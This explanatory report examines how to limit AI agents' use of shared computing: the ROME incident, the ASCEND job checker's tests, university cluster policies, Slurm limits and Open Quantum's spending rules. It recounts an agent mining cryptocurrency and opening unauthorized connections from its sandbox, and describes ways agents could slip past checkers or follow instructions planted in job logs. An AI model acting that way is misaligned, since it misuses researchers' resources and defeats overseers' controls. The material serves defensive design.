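The developers trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks and training strengthened the behaviour that scored well. The model ran commands in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

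The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning at irregular times over several training runs. When they compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They also found from the logs that the agent had started the actions itself. It had diverted GPUs from training to mining and opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine, although neither was part of any task it had been given.

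The paper attributes this behaviour to reinforcement learning. Its account of the episode does not say how many GPU-hours were lost or what they cost. The evidence comes only from the developers. Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* that they and Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters' questions.

The platform that ran ROME's sandboxes already had a form of pre-execution check. *Let It Flow* describes a central service that decides whether to admit a new sandbox and assigns machines to it. Such a check can block a request for more GPUs, but it does not control what the agent does with GPUs it already has.

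A budget check has the same limit. Suppose an agent has approval for a training job on 4 GPUs for 3 hours, and it uses one of the four for mining:

3 GPUs × 3 hours of training + 1 GPU × 3 hours of mining = 12 GPU-hours

The scheduler records 12 GPU-hours, as approved. The spending rate has not changed either, so nothing triggers a cap or an alert. The budget check might reveal a sign of trouble only later, if the training falls behind and the agent asks for more time. Even then, the new request would look like one from any researcher whose job ran slowly.

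Checking the artifact's digest would not solve this problem, because an agent inside a sandbox writes and runs new programs after the approved script has started. Zhang's runtime could block the mining only if those new programs had to go through it.

A firewall outside the sandbox exposed ROME by watching traffic while the job was running. A stricter firewall would block every outside connection that the task does not need. Mining would then be pointless in most cases, because a miner has to send its results to a network to earn anything. The ROME platform could set outbound traffic rules for each sandbox, and when the alerts arrived, faulty rules were among the first causes the developers suspected.

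The developers responded by adding training examples in which the agent encounters a security problem and acts safely. Axios reports that they also tightened the model's restrictions. The training may make mining less likely, but it cannot block a command.

A time limit is a simpler safeguard that schedulers already enforce. The most GPU time an agent can divert is the number of GPUs it holds multiplied by the time left on them. For the job above, that is 12 GPU-hours if the agent starts mining on all four GPUs immediately. If it holds the same four GPUs for 30 days with no time limit, it could divert up to 2,880 GPU-hours before anyone has to approve another request.

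## ASCEND: a job checker for university clusters

The ROME developers worked with a platform that could check every new sandbox, but a university researcher usually controls only a laptop and a cluster account. Liu and colleagues, at North Carolina State University and Duke University, designed the research agent ASCEND for such researchers. Its job checker, hpcrun, runs on the researcher's side and compares a request with the site's rules before passing it to the scheduler.

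ASCEND was used for real scientific work in September 2026, but none of those jobs went through the checker, hpcrun. The checker did well in a separate test.

### From the model to the cluster

ASCEND's remote model proposes each action, and a program on the researcher's computer carries it out. The researcher logs in to the cluster once, with a password and a second confirmation, and the program reuses that connection for up to eight hours. Otherwise the researcher would have to log in again for every command, and the agent could not work on its own.

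Any command sent over the shared connection runs with the researcher's full rights on the cluster, so an agent can use the researcher's allocation without knowing the password.

The agent learns a site's procedures from a skill, an instruction document for one type of job on one machine. A person reviews the skills for the clusters that the developers support. When a user links another cluster, the agent reads that site's documentation, examines the scheduler and writes its own profile of the local procedures. Later sessions follow this profile, so a mistake could persist until somebody reviews the profile. Skills and profiles are advisory.

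By contrast, hpcrun is ordinary code and always returns the same result for the same request under the same rules. A typical request specifies the cluster, one GPU, a limit of two hours and the program train.py. hpcrun checks these values, searches the job's text for prohibited content and holds any request whose node-hours exceed a threshold (a node is one computer in the cluster).

A separate program helps choose which machine will run the job. It looks up which machines are free, gets a recommendation from the model and asks the researcher to confirm. Liu and colleagues examined twelve routing requests. Seven could run on only one machine and one could not run anywhere, so fixed rules would have settled those eight without a model.

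### The proposed action contract

Liu and colleagues also propose an action contract, a short structured record that the agent would have to submit with each action. A trusted validator would accept the action only if every field passed. The table compares their example with what they report about version 0.5.0 of hpcrun.

| Field | Example | Proposed check | In hpcrun 0.5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Submit | May the agent do this at all? | Prepares and submits jobs, with no separate permission for each operation |
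| Project | The folder tensor-demo | May the agent work on this project? | Checks that output stays in permitted folders |
| Site | Hazel, an NC State cluster | Which site's rules apply? | Takes the site as an option and applies its rules |
| Resources | 1 GPU, 2 hours, 32 GB of memory | Does the site allow this much? | Checks the requested resources |
| Budget | 2 retries, 8.0 GPU-hours | Does total use stay within the approved amount? | Compares each request with one threshold and keeps no running total |

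The budget field is the furthest from working. In the example, each attempt can use 2 GPU-hours. If "2 retries" means two attempts after the first, the agent can make three:

3 attempts × 1 GPU × 2 hours = 6 GPU-hours, within the budget of 8.0

The retry limit would stop the agent before it spent the whole budget, whereas hpcrun today would let every such attempt through. The agent could also split a large job. A request for 10.0 node-hours exceeds the 8.0 threshold Liu and colleagues used in their test, but two requests for 5.0 each would pass. An agent might split a job for a good reason, such as saving its progress halfway, and avoid the person's review without meaning to.

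The contract's budget is also in GPU-hours, while the tested threshold is in node-hours. On a node with four GPUs, 8.0 node-hours can amount to 32 GPU-hours, so a site that switched units without converting the number would allow a quarter as much computing or four times as much, depending on the direction of the switch.

Clusters have reason to worry about many small requests, which a threshold on single requests is least useful against. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and Pan (2026) measured activity on high-performance computing (HPC) systems. They found that users who ran coding agents made up 19.5 percent of users observed but accounted for 55.8 percent of job submissions and 42.7 percent of GPU-hours. From these shares, users who ran agents submitted on average about five times as many jobs as other users, but their average job used only about 60 percent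 as many GPU-hours. Agents may not have caused the difference, because heavy users of a cluster may also be quicker to adopt them.

A cumulative budget is feasible when a program outside the agent tracks usage. *Scientist World* (2026) describes one called Nexus, which sits between research agents and the machines. A job can run only if it fits the project's resource limits, its cap on simultaneous use, and its remaining GPU-hours. Nexus also lets the agent review a long job partway through and cancel it if the early results are poor, which saves GPU-hours that would be used if jobs were checked only before launch.

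For its totals to be reliable, ASCEND would also need to reserve budget before each submission. If Slurm accepts a job but the connection drops before the laptop receives the job number, the agent may assume that the submission failed and send it again. Liu and colleagues say that ASCEND does not yet detect such duplicates. Both copies would then run, and a budget that counted only confirmed submissions would miss one of them. The reservations would cover both copies until the agent could check the queue.

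The contract has a field for the project folder but none for the exact program, and the agent can edit the files in that folder after the check. It also has no field for the account to charge, so an agent whose user belongs to several projects could satisfy every field and still charge the job to the wrong account.

### Thirty bad requests and fourteen good ones

Liu and colleagues tested hpcrun without a language model. They wrote 30 rule-breaking requests in seven classes and gave them to the validator in a temporary workspace that sent nothing to a scheduler.

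| Class of violation | Tests | Rejected | Held | An example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | 10 | 10 | 0 | A command that opens a file to every user |
| Commands hidden in the job specification | 4 | 4 | 0 | A forbidden command in an environment variable |
| Injected scheduler options | 3 | 3 | 0 | A line break inside the job's name |
| Forbidden paths | 3 | 3 | 0 | Output outside the permitted folders |
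| Budget and approval | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10.0 node-hours against a threshold of 8.0 |
| Invalid specifications | 4 | 4 | 0 | A request in the wrong form |
| Evading the text search | 3 | 3 | 0 | A violation after six megabytes of filler |
| Total | 30 | 29 | 1 | |

hpcrun rejected 29 requests and named the rule that each one broke. It held the request for 10.0 node-hours, as its designers intended, and accepted none.

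Some of these tests contained problems that are harder to catch than an ordinary mistake. A Slurm script begins with special comment lines that set options such as the job's name. If the name contains a line break, the text after it starts a new line, which the cluster may treat as a command. A checker that looked only at the program's code would miss this, but hpcrun caught it, along with shell symbols hidden in the partition and queue fields.

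The validator did worse on legitimate requests. It denied 3 of 14, or 21.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7.6 to 47.6 percent. It denied all three because hpcrun searches for prohibited words without analyzing what the text does, so it cannot distinguish a command from a warning against using that command. The warnings in these requests were in a shell script comment, a README file and a docstring (a description inside Python code).

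The search can distinguish some acceptable commands from similar prohibited ones. It accepted a program called sudoku_solver, although the name begins with "sudo", the command for acting as an administrator. It also allowed chmod 755, which lets other users read and run a file, but prohibited chmod 777, which lets them change it too.

A false denial could lead an agent to delete the warning, since that is the easiest way to get the job through, and the next person to edit the script would not see it. hpcrun cannot ignore all comments, because Slurm reads its options from comment lines. A better rule might hold a request when the prohibited words appear only in a comment or a README, so that a person could release it after a quick look.

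Word matching can also miss a forbidden command that a program assembles from fragments while it runs, because the complete command never appears in a file. Liu and colleagues describe no probe that does this, but they warn that a text search cannot guard against everything a submitted program might do.

### How much zero out of thirty shows

A validator that accepted none of 30 violations may still accept some in use. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a rate from a small number of tests, gives an upper bound. When the count is zero, the formula is short:

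upper bound = z² ÷ (n + z²)

Here n is the number of tests and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, so z² is about 3.84:

3.84 ÷ (30 + 3.84) = 0.114, or about 11 percent

The result is therefore compatible with a validator that accepts roughly one violation in nine. Even if the true rate were 5 percent, the validator would reject all 30 violations about 21 percent of the time (0.95^30). To lower the upper bound to 1 percent, the testers would need about 380 violations with none accepted.

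The bound is much weaker for a single class. Only three tests were attempts to evade the text search, and zero out of three gives an upper bound of 56 percent.

Even the 11 percent would hold only if the 30 tests were a random sample of the violations that agents will attempt. Liu and colleagues point out that the sample was not random, because they built the tests to cover known classes of violation, including ten tests for the ten rules on prohibited content. Such tests can show that the rules work as written, but they are unlikely to reveal a harmful action that no rule covers. Agents' real violations might be easier to catch than these, or they might mostly fall outside the rules, and the tests don't show which.

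The interval for false denials has the same limitation. A group that documents its code carefully, with many warnings, could have more than 21.4 percent of its requests denied, while one that writes few comments could have almost none denied. A better estimate would come from recording every denial during a month of normal use and asking the researchers which ones were wrong.

### A forty-point advantage that disappeared

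Liu and colleagues also tested whether ASCEND helps a model write correct submissions. They gave five requirements to an agent using ASCEND and to a general coding agent. Both agents had the same model and site documentation, and each attempted every requirement twice. A script that could not diagnose or repair anything attempted each requirement once. The agents only wrote the submission files, and no job ran.

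| | Correct submissions | 95 percent interval | Average turns | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with ASCEND | 10 of 10 | 72 to 100 percent | 5.3 | 36 seconds |
| General coding agent | 10 of 10 | 72 to 100 percent | 2.9 | 30 seconds |
| Script | 1 of 5 | 4 to 62 percent | | |

The script failed on exactly the four requirements that contained a planted fault, so the task could distinguish good submissions from bad ones. The two agents' results did not differ, except that the agent with ASCEND took more turns. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the agents are equally good.

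The grading program initially passed 10 of 10 attempts by the agent with ASCEND and 6 of 10 by the general agent. The agent with ASCEND wrote structured specifications, which state a path directly, while the general agent wrote shell scripts, which may store part of a path in a variable. The grader failed to follow some of these variables and marked correct scripts as wrong. Liu and colleagues made five corrections, all to rules that had penalized scripts, and four of the general agent's attempts changed from failure to success.

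They then tried the corrected grader on new examples. It rejected all 11 bad submissions and accepted 5 of 6 good ones, wrongly rejecting a README that described prohibited actions. They say the grader still needs a test on submissions that played no part in the corrections, because they had corrected it after seeing the agents' answers.

Another of their graders, which checks numerical results after a job finishes, had a similar problem. They inserted ten defects into a working program, and the grader at first caught only six. Three of the misses came from mistakes in the test. In the fourth, the program had switched to less precise arithmetic and the grader had loosened its tolerance to match. After they fixed these problems, the grader caught all ten. Testing it only on correct programs would not have revealed that it missed defects.

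The general agent's perfect score makes it harder to tell what hpcrun adds. Liu and colleagues conclude that a capable model follows a rule stated plainly in the documentation, and that a checker is more likely to help with requests that must be refused or during recovery from a failed job. The comparison tested neither case, because the agent received no feedback from the validator while it worked.

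### The way around hpcrun

An agent using ASCEND can bypass hpcrun by running sbatch. Liu and colleagues report that all four of their scientific cases reached the scheduler through ordinary commands.

In one case, a job running on two GPUs contained a deliberately planted fault. The job failed after 2 minutes and 47 seconds, the agent changed one line, and the repaired job started 29 seconds after the log recorded the failure. In another, the agent reproduced a published evaluation of a weather-forecasting model, matching its curves to within about 2.4 percent on average. The agent also adapted a landslide and mass-flow simulator to use several processor cores, which cut a production run from about twelve hours to about two. That work exposed two errors in the original simulator, one of which had been changing its results.

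These cases are good evidence that an agent can do useful work on a shared cluster, but they provide no evidence about hpcrun and little about how the agent behaves unsupervised, because an author supervised each case and approved the resource requests. The team did not keep transcripts of the agent's sessions, so nobody else can check how much the author contributed.

The repair case also shows how quickly an agent could spend an allowance. Suppose the repair had failed every time and the agent had kept resubmitting at the same pace, with no wait in the queue. Each cycle would take 196 seconds, so about 147 attempts would fit into the eight hours of one login:

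147 attempts × 2 GPUs × 167 seconds ≈ 13.6 GPU-hours

Each request could be far below the 8.0 node-hour threshold, so hpcrun would probably not have stopped this loop even if the agent had used hpcrun. The proposed limit of two retries would have ended the loop after the third attempt.

An optional checker works best with an agent that is trying to follow the rules. Such an agent will usually send its jobs through hpcrun if told to, and hpcrun can then catch its mistakes. But an agent that ignores a rule about jobs may also ignore the instruction to use hpcrun, so the requests that most need to be refused may never reach the checker.

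Agents sometimes break such instructions. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions prohibited training on the cluster's login machines. The agent broke the rule once, early in the project, so the researchers added a wrapper script that rejected any training command outside a Slurm job. A single violation doesn't show how often this happens.

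Hostile text can also redirect an agent that would otherwise comply. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, describes an agent that reads a failed job's log to repair the job. The agent follows instructions planted in the log and launches an unrelated job or reads files from another of the user's projects. The account is valid and has permission for each action, so the cluster records nothing unusual. hpcrun would probably accept the unrelated job too, if it was small and contained no prohibited words. The action contract's project field could help by letting a validator refuse work outside the assigned project, but a harmful job inside that project would still pass. Li reports no attack success rates and is developing a benchmark to measure them.

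A researcher could close much of this gap without the computing centre's help. They could run hpcrun under a second user account on the laptop and give only that account access to the shared connection. The second account should also own the policy files. They are currently ordinary files owned by the researcher, so an agent with the researcher's command line could raise the threshold itself. Setting this up would take some work, because the agent also uses the connection to read logs and edit files, and the second account would have to provide those operations but not sbatch.

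A program that passes the check would still run with the researcher's permissions on the cluster. If the site accepts jobs submitted from its compute nodes, the program could submit more jobs, and only the scheduler's own limits would apply to them.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime* takes a stricter approach.

The system in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) checks each command before launch and then runs every process of the job under a supervisor. The supervisor pauses the job if its authorization lapses and kills it if somebody tampers with the security hardware. This adds about three seconds to each job's start. The design also requires a hardware device on every node, which a researcher with an ordinary account cannot install. The system's developers have not yet tested it across many nodes.

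Liu and colleagues defend ASCEND mainly on practical grounds. It needs a laptop, an account on each machine and a shared connection, and no institution has to build or run a service for it. A researcher can also link a cluster at another university. This ease of setup is an advantage, since a checker that catches common mistakes today may be more useful than a stronger one that a computing centre never installs. However, the centre cannot rely on hpcrun to protect its other users, because each researcher decides whether to use it and sets its rules.

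A full comparison would run agents with and without an enforced checker on the team's sixteen test tasks, twelve of which contain a planted fault. Liu and colleagues have not done this because an agent without a checker might submit harmful jobs to a shared cluster. They would need an isolated cluster or a private test queue. Until someone runs that experiment, close supervision remains the main safeguard for work like theirs. Duke University similarly advises users of the Duke Compute Cluster, which is not the system in the four cases, to avoid giving agents broad, unattended control over job submission.

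## What three university computing centres allow agents to do

A computing centre that cannot count on each researcher to run a checker like hpcrun has to set its own rules. In 2026 three American universities published quite different rules. The University of Arizona requires a person to approve everything an agent does on its clusters. The University of Southern California (USC) installs a checker on its own clusters. Purdue University offers agents tools for submitting jobs and leaves the permission settings to the researcher.

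Researchers reach a cluster through a login machine, which many people share for editing files and submitting jobs. Heavy work belongs on the compute machines, where the scheduler decides when each job runs and records what it uses. A simulation started directly on the login machine bypasses the scheduler, so nobody pays for the computing time, and it may slow down other people's commands.

Suppose an agent has to run a simulation on 16 processor cores for four hours. It first tries to start the simulation on the login machine with mpirun, a command that runs one program as several cooperating processes. It then writes a batch script and submits the simulation properly, with sbatch.

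### Approval of each action at Arizona

According to the University of Arizona's *Agentic AI*, an agent may submit or change a job, or run a system command, only if the user has explicitly approved that action. The university bans unattended control of jobs, files and processes.

The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* separates coding assistants from agents. A coding assistant writes, explains or edits code while the researcher decides what to run and which jobs to submit. The same program becomes an agent once the researcher lets it execute commands or submit jobs independently. Training a neural network or running a chatbot on the cluster doesn't count as using an agent, unless the chatbot can execute commands.

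Arizona also prohibits autonomous workflows, in which an agent acts repeatedly "without individual human approval" until it reaches a goal. One example the university gives is an agent that changes a job's resource request and resubmits it. Under this policy, ASCEND could have resubmitted its repaired job only if a person had approved the new submission. The policy also does not accept safeguards that exist only as instructions in the agent's prompt.

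The policy doesn't describe any software that checks for approval before a job runs. Staff can terminate a job that looks like the work of an unsupervised agent, even before they know what the user intended. Researchers don't have to keep a record of what they approved, so a later dispute could be hard to settle.

Many coding agents let the user approve a command once for the rest of the session. Arizona's documents don't mention this option, although "individual" approval seems to rule it out. They also don't cover an agent that writes an ordinary script to resubmit failed jobs. If the researcher reads that script and starts it, a loop runs unattended, but no AI makes the decisions.

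### A preinstalled checker at USC

USC puts its checks on the clusters themselves. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a guide from USC's Center for Advanced Research Computing (CARC), describes three layers of checks that come with Claude Code and Codex on the center's two clusters, Discovery and Endeavour.

- A file of cluster rules, which the model reads in every session. This is advisory.
- Fixed permission rules that allow, deny or ask. The administrator account owns the file, so users cannot loosen the rules in the supported program, and USC has turned off the mode that skips all prompts.
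- A hook, which is a script that runs before each shell command or file action. It reads the command, then blocks it, asks the user or allows it, and writes the answer to an audit log.

The hook can apply rules that depend on the situation. For example, it blocks a command to delete files in another group's project folder, even if the file permissions would let the user delete them.

USC's team tested the hook on hundreds of made-up tool calls, without executing any of them, and confirmed that each got the expected answer. During a maintenance period, the team ran the agents through more than sixty realistic scenarios on the clusters and adjusted the rules based on the results. A new set of scenarios would give a fairer estimate of how well the rules work, since the team tuned them on these. The guide gives no rate of false denials, which were the main weakness in hpcrun's test, but USC asks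 users to report anything that blocks legitimate work.

A user can avoid all of this by installing another copy of the agent. USC acknowledges this and points out that a firm boundary would also need network and credential controls.

Purdue ran into the same problem but, unlike USC, withdrew its controls after testing them. These were published settings for five coding agents, which Purdue had described as enforced on its clusters. *Harness Settings (Retired)*, from Purdue's Rosen Center for Advanced Computing (RCAC), explains that researchers install and configure their own agents, which a system-wide file "does not reliably control". (A harness is the program that runs a model as an agent.) USC's checker is probably still worth having if most people use the copy that the centre installed, since they get the checks automatically. Neither centre reports how many people use its installed copy.

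### Tools and advice at Purdue

Purdue now concentrates on giving agents accurate information and convenient tools. Purdue RCAC's *RCAC MCP Servers* describes three prototype MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. The one for cluster work, rcac-mcp, runs on the researcher's computer and sends commands over their existing connection. Through it, the agent can look up storage quotas and account balances, submit and cancel jobs, and read and write files.

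The server creates no new password or key, so the centre does not have to run a service, but the agent has exactly the same access as the researcher. One of the server's tools, run_command, executes any shell command. A researcher who sets the agent to ask before it uses the sbatch tool would also need to restrict run_command, because the agent could run sbatch through it. Another of the servers, globus-mcp, can also start computing work by sending Python functions to remote machines.

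Purdue RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations* tells researchers to read a script before submitting it and not to let an agent submit jobs unattended. The centre warns that a loop resubmitting a failing GPU job can use up an allocation in hours. It recommends letting the agent run harmless lookups without asking, such as listing the accounts it can charge, so that it doesn't invent an account name. It also warns that a container offers little protection on its clusters because, by default, programs inside the container can write to the researcher's real files.

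In the conference talk *Hello Computer*, Purdue scientist Lentner (2026) demonstrated the cluster server with a small physics simulation. The researcher asked for the run and chose the partition. The agent then copied the program to the cluster, wrote the batch script, submitted it, waited 11 minutes for the job to finish and analysed the output. The slides show no separate approval of the script, a step Arizona would have required. They also show how much work an agent could save a researcher when nothing goes wrong.

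### The 16-core simulation at each centre

The rules lead to different results for the same simulation:

| Agent's action | Arizona | USC | Purdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs mpirun on the login machine | Prohibited, even with the user's approval | The hook blocks it and tells the agent to use Slurm | Prohibited, but the server can pass the command on |
| Runs the same simulation there as a Python script | Prohibited, even with approval | The hook asks the user | Prohibited, but the server can pass the command on |
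| Submits it with sbatch | Allowed if the user approves | The user sees the script and has to approve | The server can submit it, and the researcher's settings decide whether the agent asks first |
| Resubmits it after a failure | Needs a new approval | Asks the user again | Purdue advises against doing this unattended |

Only USC's hook would stop mpirun before it starts. But the hook checks the command, and a Python script can also start 16 processes. USC prompts the user to approve a plain Python command so that people can run quick tests, but the command doesn't show how many cores the script will use. A user who assumes the script is a quick test could approve four hours of heavy computing on the login machine.

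MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, has a stricter rule for its login machines. Its *Agentic Coding Best Practices* bans AI agents from them, and a script there kills any it finds. Recognising an agent program is easier than judging how much work a command will cause. However, the script would probably miss an agent that runs on a researcher's laptop and connects as Purdue recommends, because that agent sends only ordinary commands to the cluster.

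For the batch job, Purdue's information might help more than an approval prompt would. Every job on its Gautschi cluster has to name an account and a partition, and should also state a time limit and a QOS (quality of service), a job class with its own priority, price and limits. The standby class runs jobs of up to four hours at low priority without charge, according to Purdue RCAC's *Using AI Agents on Gautschi*. The batch job, a four-hour simulation, just fits. An agent that had read this could run it for free, whereas a person approving the script might not notice that it requested the paid class.

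An agent may not have read the cluster's information files. According to Purdue RCAC's *Shared Context*, none of the five coding agents that Purdue supports loads them automatically, so the researcher has to connect them once on each cluster. An agent that uses the MCP server gets the files only if it asks for them or the researcher attaches them.

None of the three centres sets a maximum number of retries. At USC, a researcher could keep approving resubmissions of a failing simulation for hours, and the guide describes no check of the remaining budget. The scheduler therefore has to limit how much the agent can use.

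### Limits in the scheduler

Slurm's controller applies its limits to the user and the account charged for the job, whether the job came from USC's supported program, a private copy of Claude Code, Purdue's server or a person. An agent that bypasses every check on its own side still has to submit the job to the controller.

Administrators can set limits for a whole account, for one user within it, or for a job class. Each run of the simulation takes:

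16 cores × 240 minutes = 3,840 core-minutes

The table shows how four of the limits SchedMD describes would affect a user whose agent submits many copies of this job. The values are invented, and each limit applies on its own.

| Limit on one user | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs queued or running at once | 10 | Slurm refuses the eleventh |
| Jobs running at once | 4 | The fifth waits in the queue |
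| Core-minutes committed to running jobs | 8,000 | Two jobs start, committing 7,680, and the third waits |
| Core-minutes used in total | 38,400 | Ten jobs run to the end, and no more start |

The limit on committed core-minutes works as a reservation, because Slurm counts the time limits of the jobs that are running.

A loop that waits for each job to fail before submitting the next never has more than one job in the system, so limits on simultaneous jobs don't affect it. Only the limit on total use will stop it. Lentner lists quotas and job-count limits among the protections against an agent that quickly uses up an allocation. But if the quota is the project's whole allocation, the loop stops only when nothing is left. A smaller cap on the individual user would leave the rest for colleagues.

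Even this cap allows many failed runs that each use little computing time. If the simulation crashes after one minute, each attempt uses 16 core-minutes, so 2,400 attempts fit under the cap and could clutter the queue. None of the user and job-class limits in SchedMD's guide applies to the number of attempts, so a centre would need a retry limit like the one Liu and colleagues propose for ASCEND.

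These limits need careful setup. Slurm doesn't enforce limits on users and accounts until administrators turn enforcement on. When several levels set the same limit, Slurm usually applies the first one it finds in a fixed order, even if a later one is stricter. In SchedMD's example, a user whose own limit is 4 running jobs can run 20 because the partition's job class allows 20. If a centre gave a researcher a low limit because of an agent, that limit might therefore have no effect.

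Slurm also does not apply a limit on a particular GPU model when a request doesn't name a model. A user limited to one GPU of that model who asks for two GPUs without naming a model may be assigned two of them. SchedMD's remedy is a submission filter, a short program written by the centre that rejects any GPU request without a model name.

According to SchedMD, this filter runs in the controller and receives the user's ID and the fields the user filled in. It can also read a batch job's script. A second function in the filter handles changes to existing jobs, so a centre can stop an agent from switching the account charged for a job after approval.

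Purdue tells agents never to submit a job without a time limit. A filter can enforce that rule, but it should reject a limit of zero as well as a missing one because, according to SchedMD, Slurm treats a limit of zero as a request for no limit.

The agent could use Slurm's test-only option to find some mistakes before it asks to submit a job. It could also show the researcher the estimated start times on two partitions. Arizona's rule on system commands would still require approval for the test. USC has the agent ask for approval before running sbatch, and its guide mentions no exception for tests.

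### What the scheduler cannot know

Slurm can detect that a job requests 16 cores for four hours, but not why. The simulation may answer the researcher's question, repeat last week's run by mistake or be unrelated to the project. The filter could search the script for suspicious words, but this would have the same drawbacks as hpcrun's text search.

Slurm also cannot detect whether an agent or a person submitted the job. Lentner notes that agents act under the researcher's own user ID and connection. The sbatch command sends the user's environment settings to the controller, and these might contain traces of an agent program, but the agent or the researcher could remove those traces. Arizona's staff therefore have to infer from behaviour whether an agent is at work, and a fast human with a good script may behave in much the same way.

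A separate user ID for the agent would solve much of this. Slurm could then enforce a smaller budget for the agent than for the researcher, and staff could find the agent's jobs immediately. The agent would need its own credentials and access to the project's files, but it must not have access to the researcher's key. Lentner lists separate identities as an open question for Purdue. Until centres offer separate IDs, they could create a job class with low limits for agents, although a researcher or an agent could choose another class.

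### What it costs to approve every job

A person can notice problems that Slurm cannot detect, such as a simulation of the wrong molecule or a charge to a colleague's grant. But the person has to read the request, and several studies from 2026 suggest that people often don't.

The best numbers come from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which classifies 290 incident reports about agents. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent's actions go through automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same incidents, the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. Because the study counts only incidents, it can't measure how often asking for approval prevented one, or how much safer careful review would be.

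People also become less careful without changing any setting. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. These are self-reports, and a researcher may look harder at a job that uses up a scarce allocation. But requests to submit the same simulation also become familiar by the tenth time. In *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, NCAR, the US atmospheric research centre, tells its users not to turn on automatic approval on shared systems. Such a rule can keep the prompts switched on, but users can still approve them without reading them.

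*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. It compares a checker that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. If reviewing each action properly takes 30 seconds, the first reviewer needs two and a half minutes a day and the second needs more than four hours, so the second will almost certainly stop reviewing properly.

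Arizona's rule comes closer to the second case because it covers system commands as well as jobs. Measurements by Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents may also increase the number of jobs to approve. USC, by contrast, lets agents edit files and run routine commands without a prompt, so a request to submit a job should stand out more.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for permission and finds that the most common prompt, a bare command on one line, is among the least informative. USC does better by showing the Slurm script, which lets the user check the account, partition and resources. Adding the core-hours the job would use and the balance left afterwards would help, and the agent could look up both with tools like Purdue's.

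Requiring approval also causes delays when nobody is there to give it. If the simulation fails at 11 pm and the researcher returns at 8 am, an agent that needs approval does nothing for nine hours. An agent that could retry by itself would have had time for two full runs, using 128 core-hours. A cap of 640 core-hours (the 38,400 core-minutes in the table) would limit how much the agent could waste overnight. Waiting for the researcher is safer if there is no cap.

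Some experienced users already divide the work this way. In *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*, a post to a mailing list for cluster specialists, Dag (2026) describes letting an agent read logs and run Slurm commands in a read-only mode, and submit jobs in a second, limited mode. Dag reviews anything that changes the system and runs it by hand.

For the 16-core simulation, a sensible arrangement would be for the researcher to approve the first batch script and for Slurm to cap the total use. The agent could then fix and resubmit the job overnight within that cap, but would have to ask again before using a different program or account. Arizona would prohibit the unattended retries. At USC, each retry would wait until someone answered a prompt. Purdue's tools would allow them, though the centre advises against them.

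Nobody has shown that this arrangement works better than approving every job. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sets up a similar comparison for everyday tasks between approving each action, automated review and rules the user writes in advance. It measures how much of the required work the agent completes, how many unwanted actions each method blocks, how many prompts the user sees and how much time they spend. A computing centre could measure the same four things on a test partition, with one group of researchers approving every job and another working under a cap.

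## Open Quantum: price quotes and spending rules for agents

A researcher who approves a Slurm script at USC can see the resources the job requests but not what it will cost. Open Quantum, a company that sells access to other firms' quantum computers, gives an agent the price of a job before the agent submits it. Its MCP server also applies spending rules to each purchase.

A quantum job runs a circuit, which is a list of operations on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The measured result is partly random, so the machine repeats the circuit many times and counts the outcomes. Open Quantum charges a fee for each job plus a fee for each repetition, called a shot, so it can calculate the price before the job runs.

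### A quote first, then a job

The server runs on the user's computer and sends requests to Open Quantum with the user's key, according to the company's *AI Agents & MCP*. Open Quantum's *Tools & spend policy* describes the two tools an agent uses to make a purchase.

1. prepare_job uploads the circuit. The platform validates it and calculates a price. The agent receives the estimated cost, the prices of the alternatives, a preview of whether the purchase will need confirmation, and an ID for the preparation. No job exists yet, and the agent has spent nothing.
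2. submit_job takes that ID and creates the job. The platform then deducts the credits and sends the circuit to the quantum computer's queue.

Between the two calls, the agent can show the researcher the quote. Open Quantum's *Client setup* suggests trying this by telling the agent to prepare a two-qubit circuit and show the quote, but not to submit the circuit yet.

The ID refers to the circuit the agent has already uploaded, along with its number of shots and machine settings. Editing the local file afterwards should therefore not change the job, whereas editing train.py can change a Slurm job that reads the file only when it starts. But submit_job also accepts an execution plan and a queue priority, and both affect the price. A researcher could approve the cheapest option and the agent could then submit a more expensive one, unless something ties the approval to both the circuit's digest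 and the price.

The agent can also skip the quote. If it gives submit_job a circuit and a machine instead of an ID, the server uploads, prices and submits the job in one call. The spending rules still apply, but the researcher can't check the price first.

Small details of a request, such as the number of shots, can decide whether it passes. On its Private plan, Open Quantum lists a price of $0.36 per job plus $0.096 per shot for IonQ's Forte-1 machine. New users get 50 free credits worth $50, which implies that one credit is worth $1.

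100 shots: $0.36 + 100 × $0.096 = $9.96

128 shots: $0.36 + 128 × $0.096 = $12.65

Open Quantum's page on spending rules gives 100 shots as the default when an agent doesn't choose a number, but its *Installation* page gives 128. A job with 100 shots stays within the server's limit of 10 credits per job, while one with 128 exceeds it, so an agent should always state the number of shots.

### Five requests under the rules

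Open Quantum has two kinds of credit. Promotional credits are free and work only on the Public plan, which costs about half as much as the Private plan. Purchased credits work on both plans.

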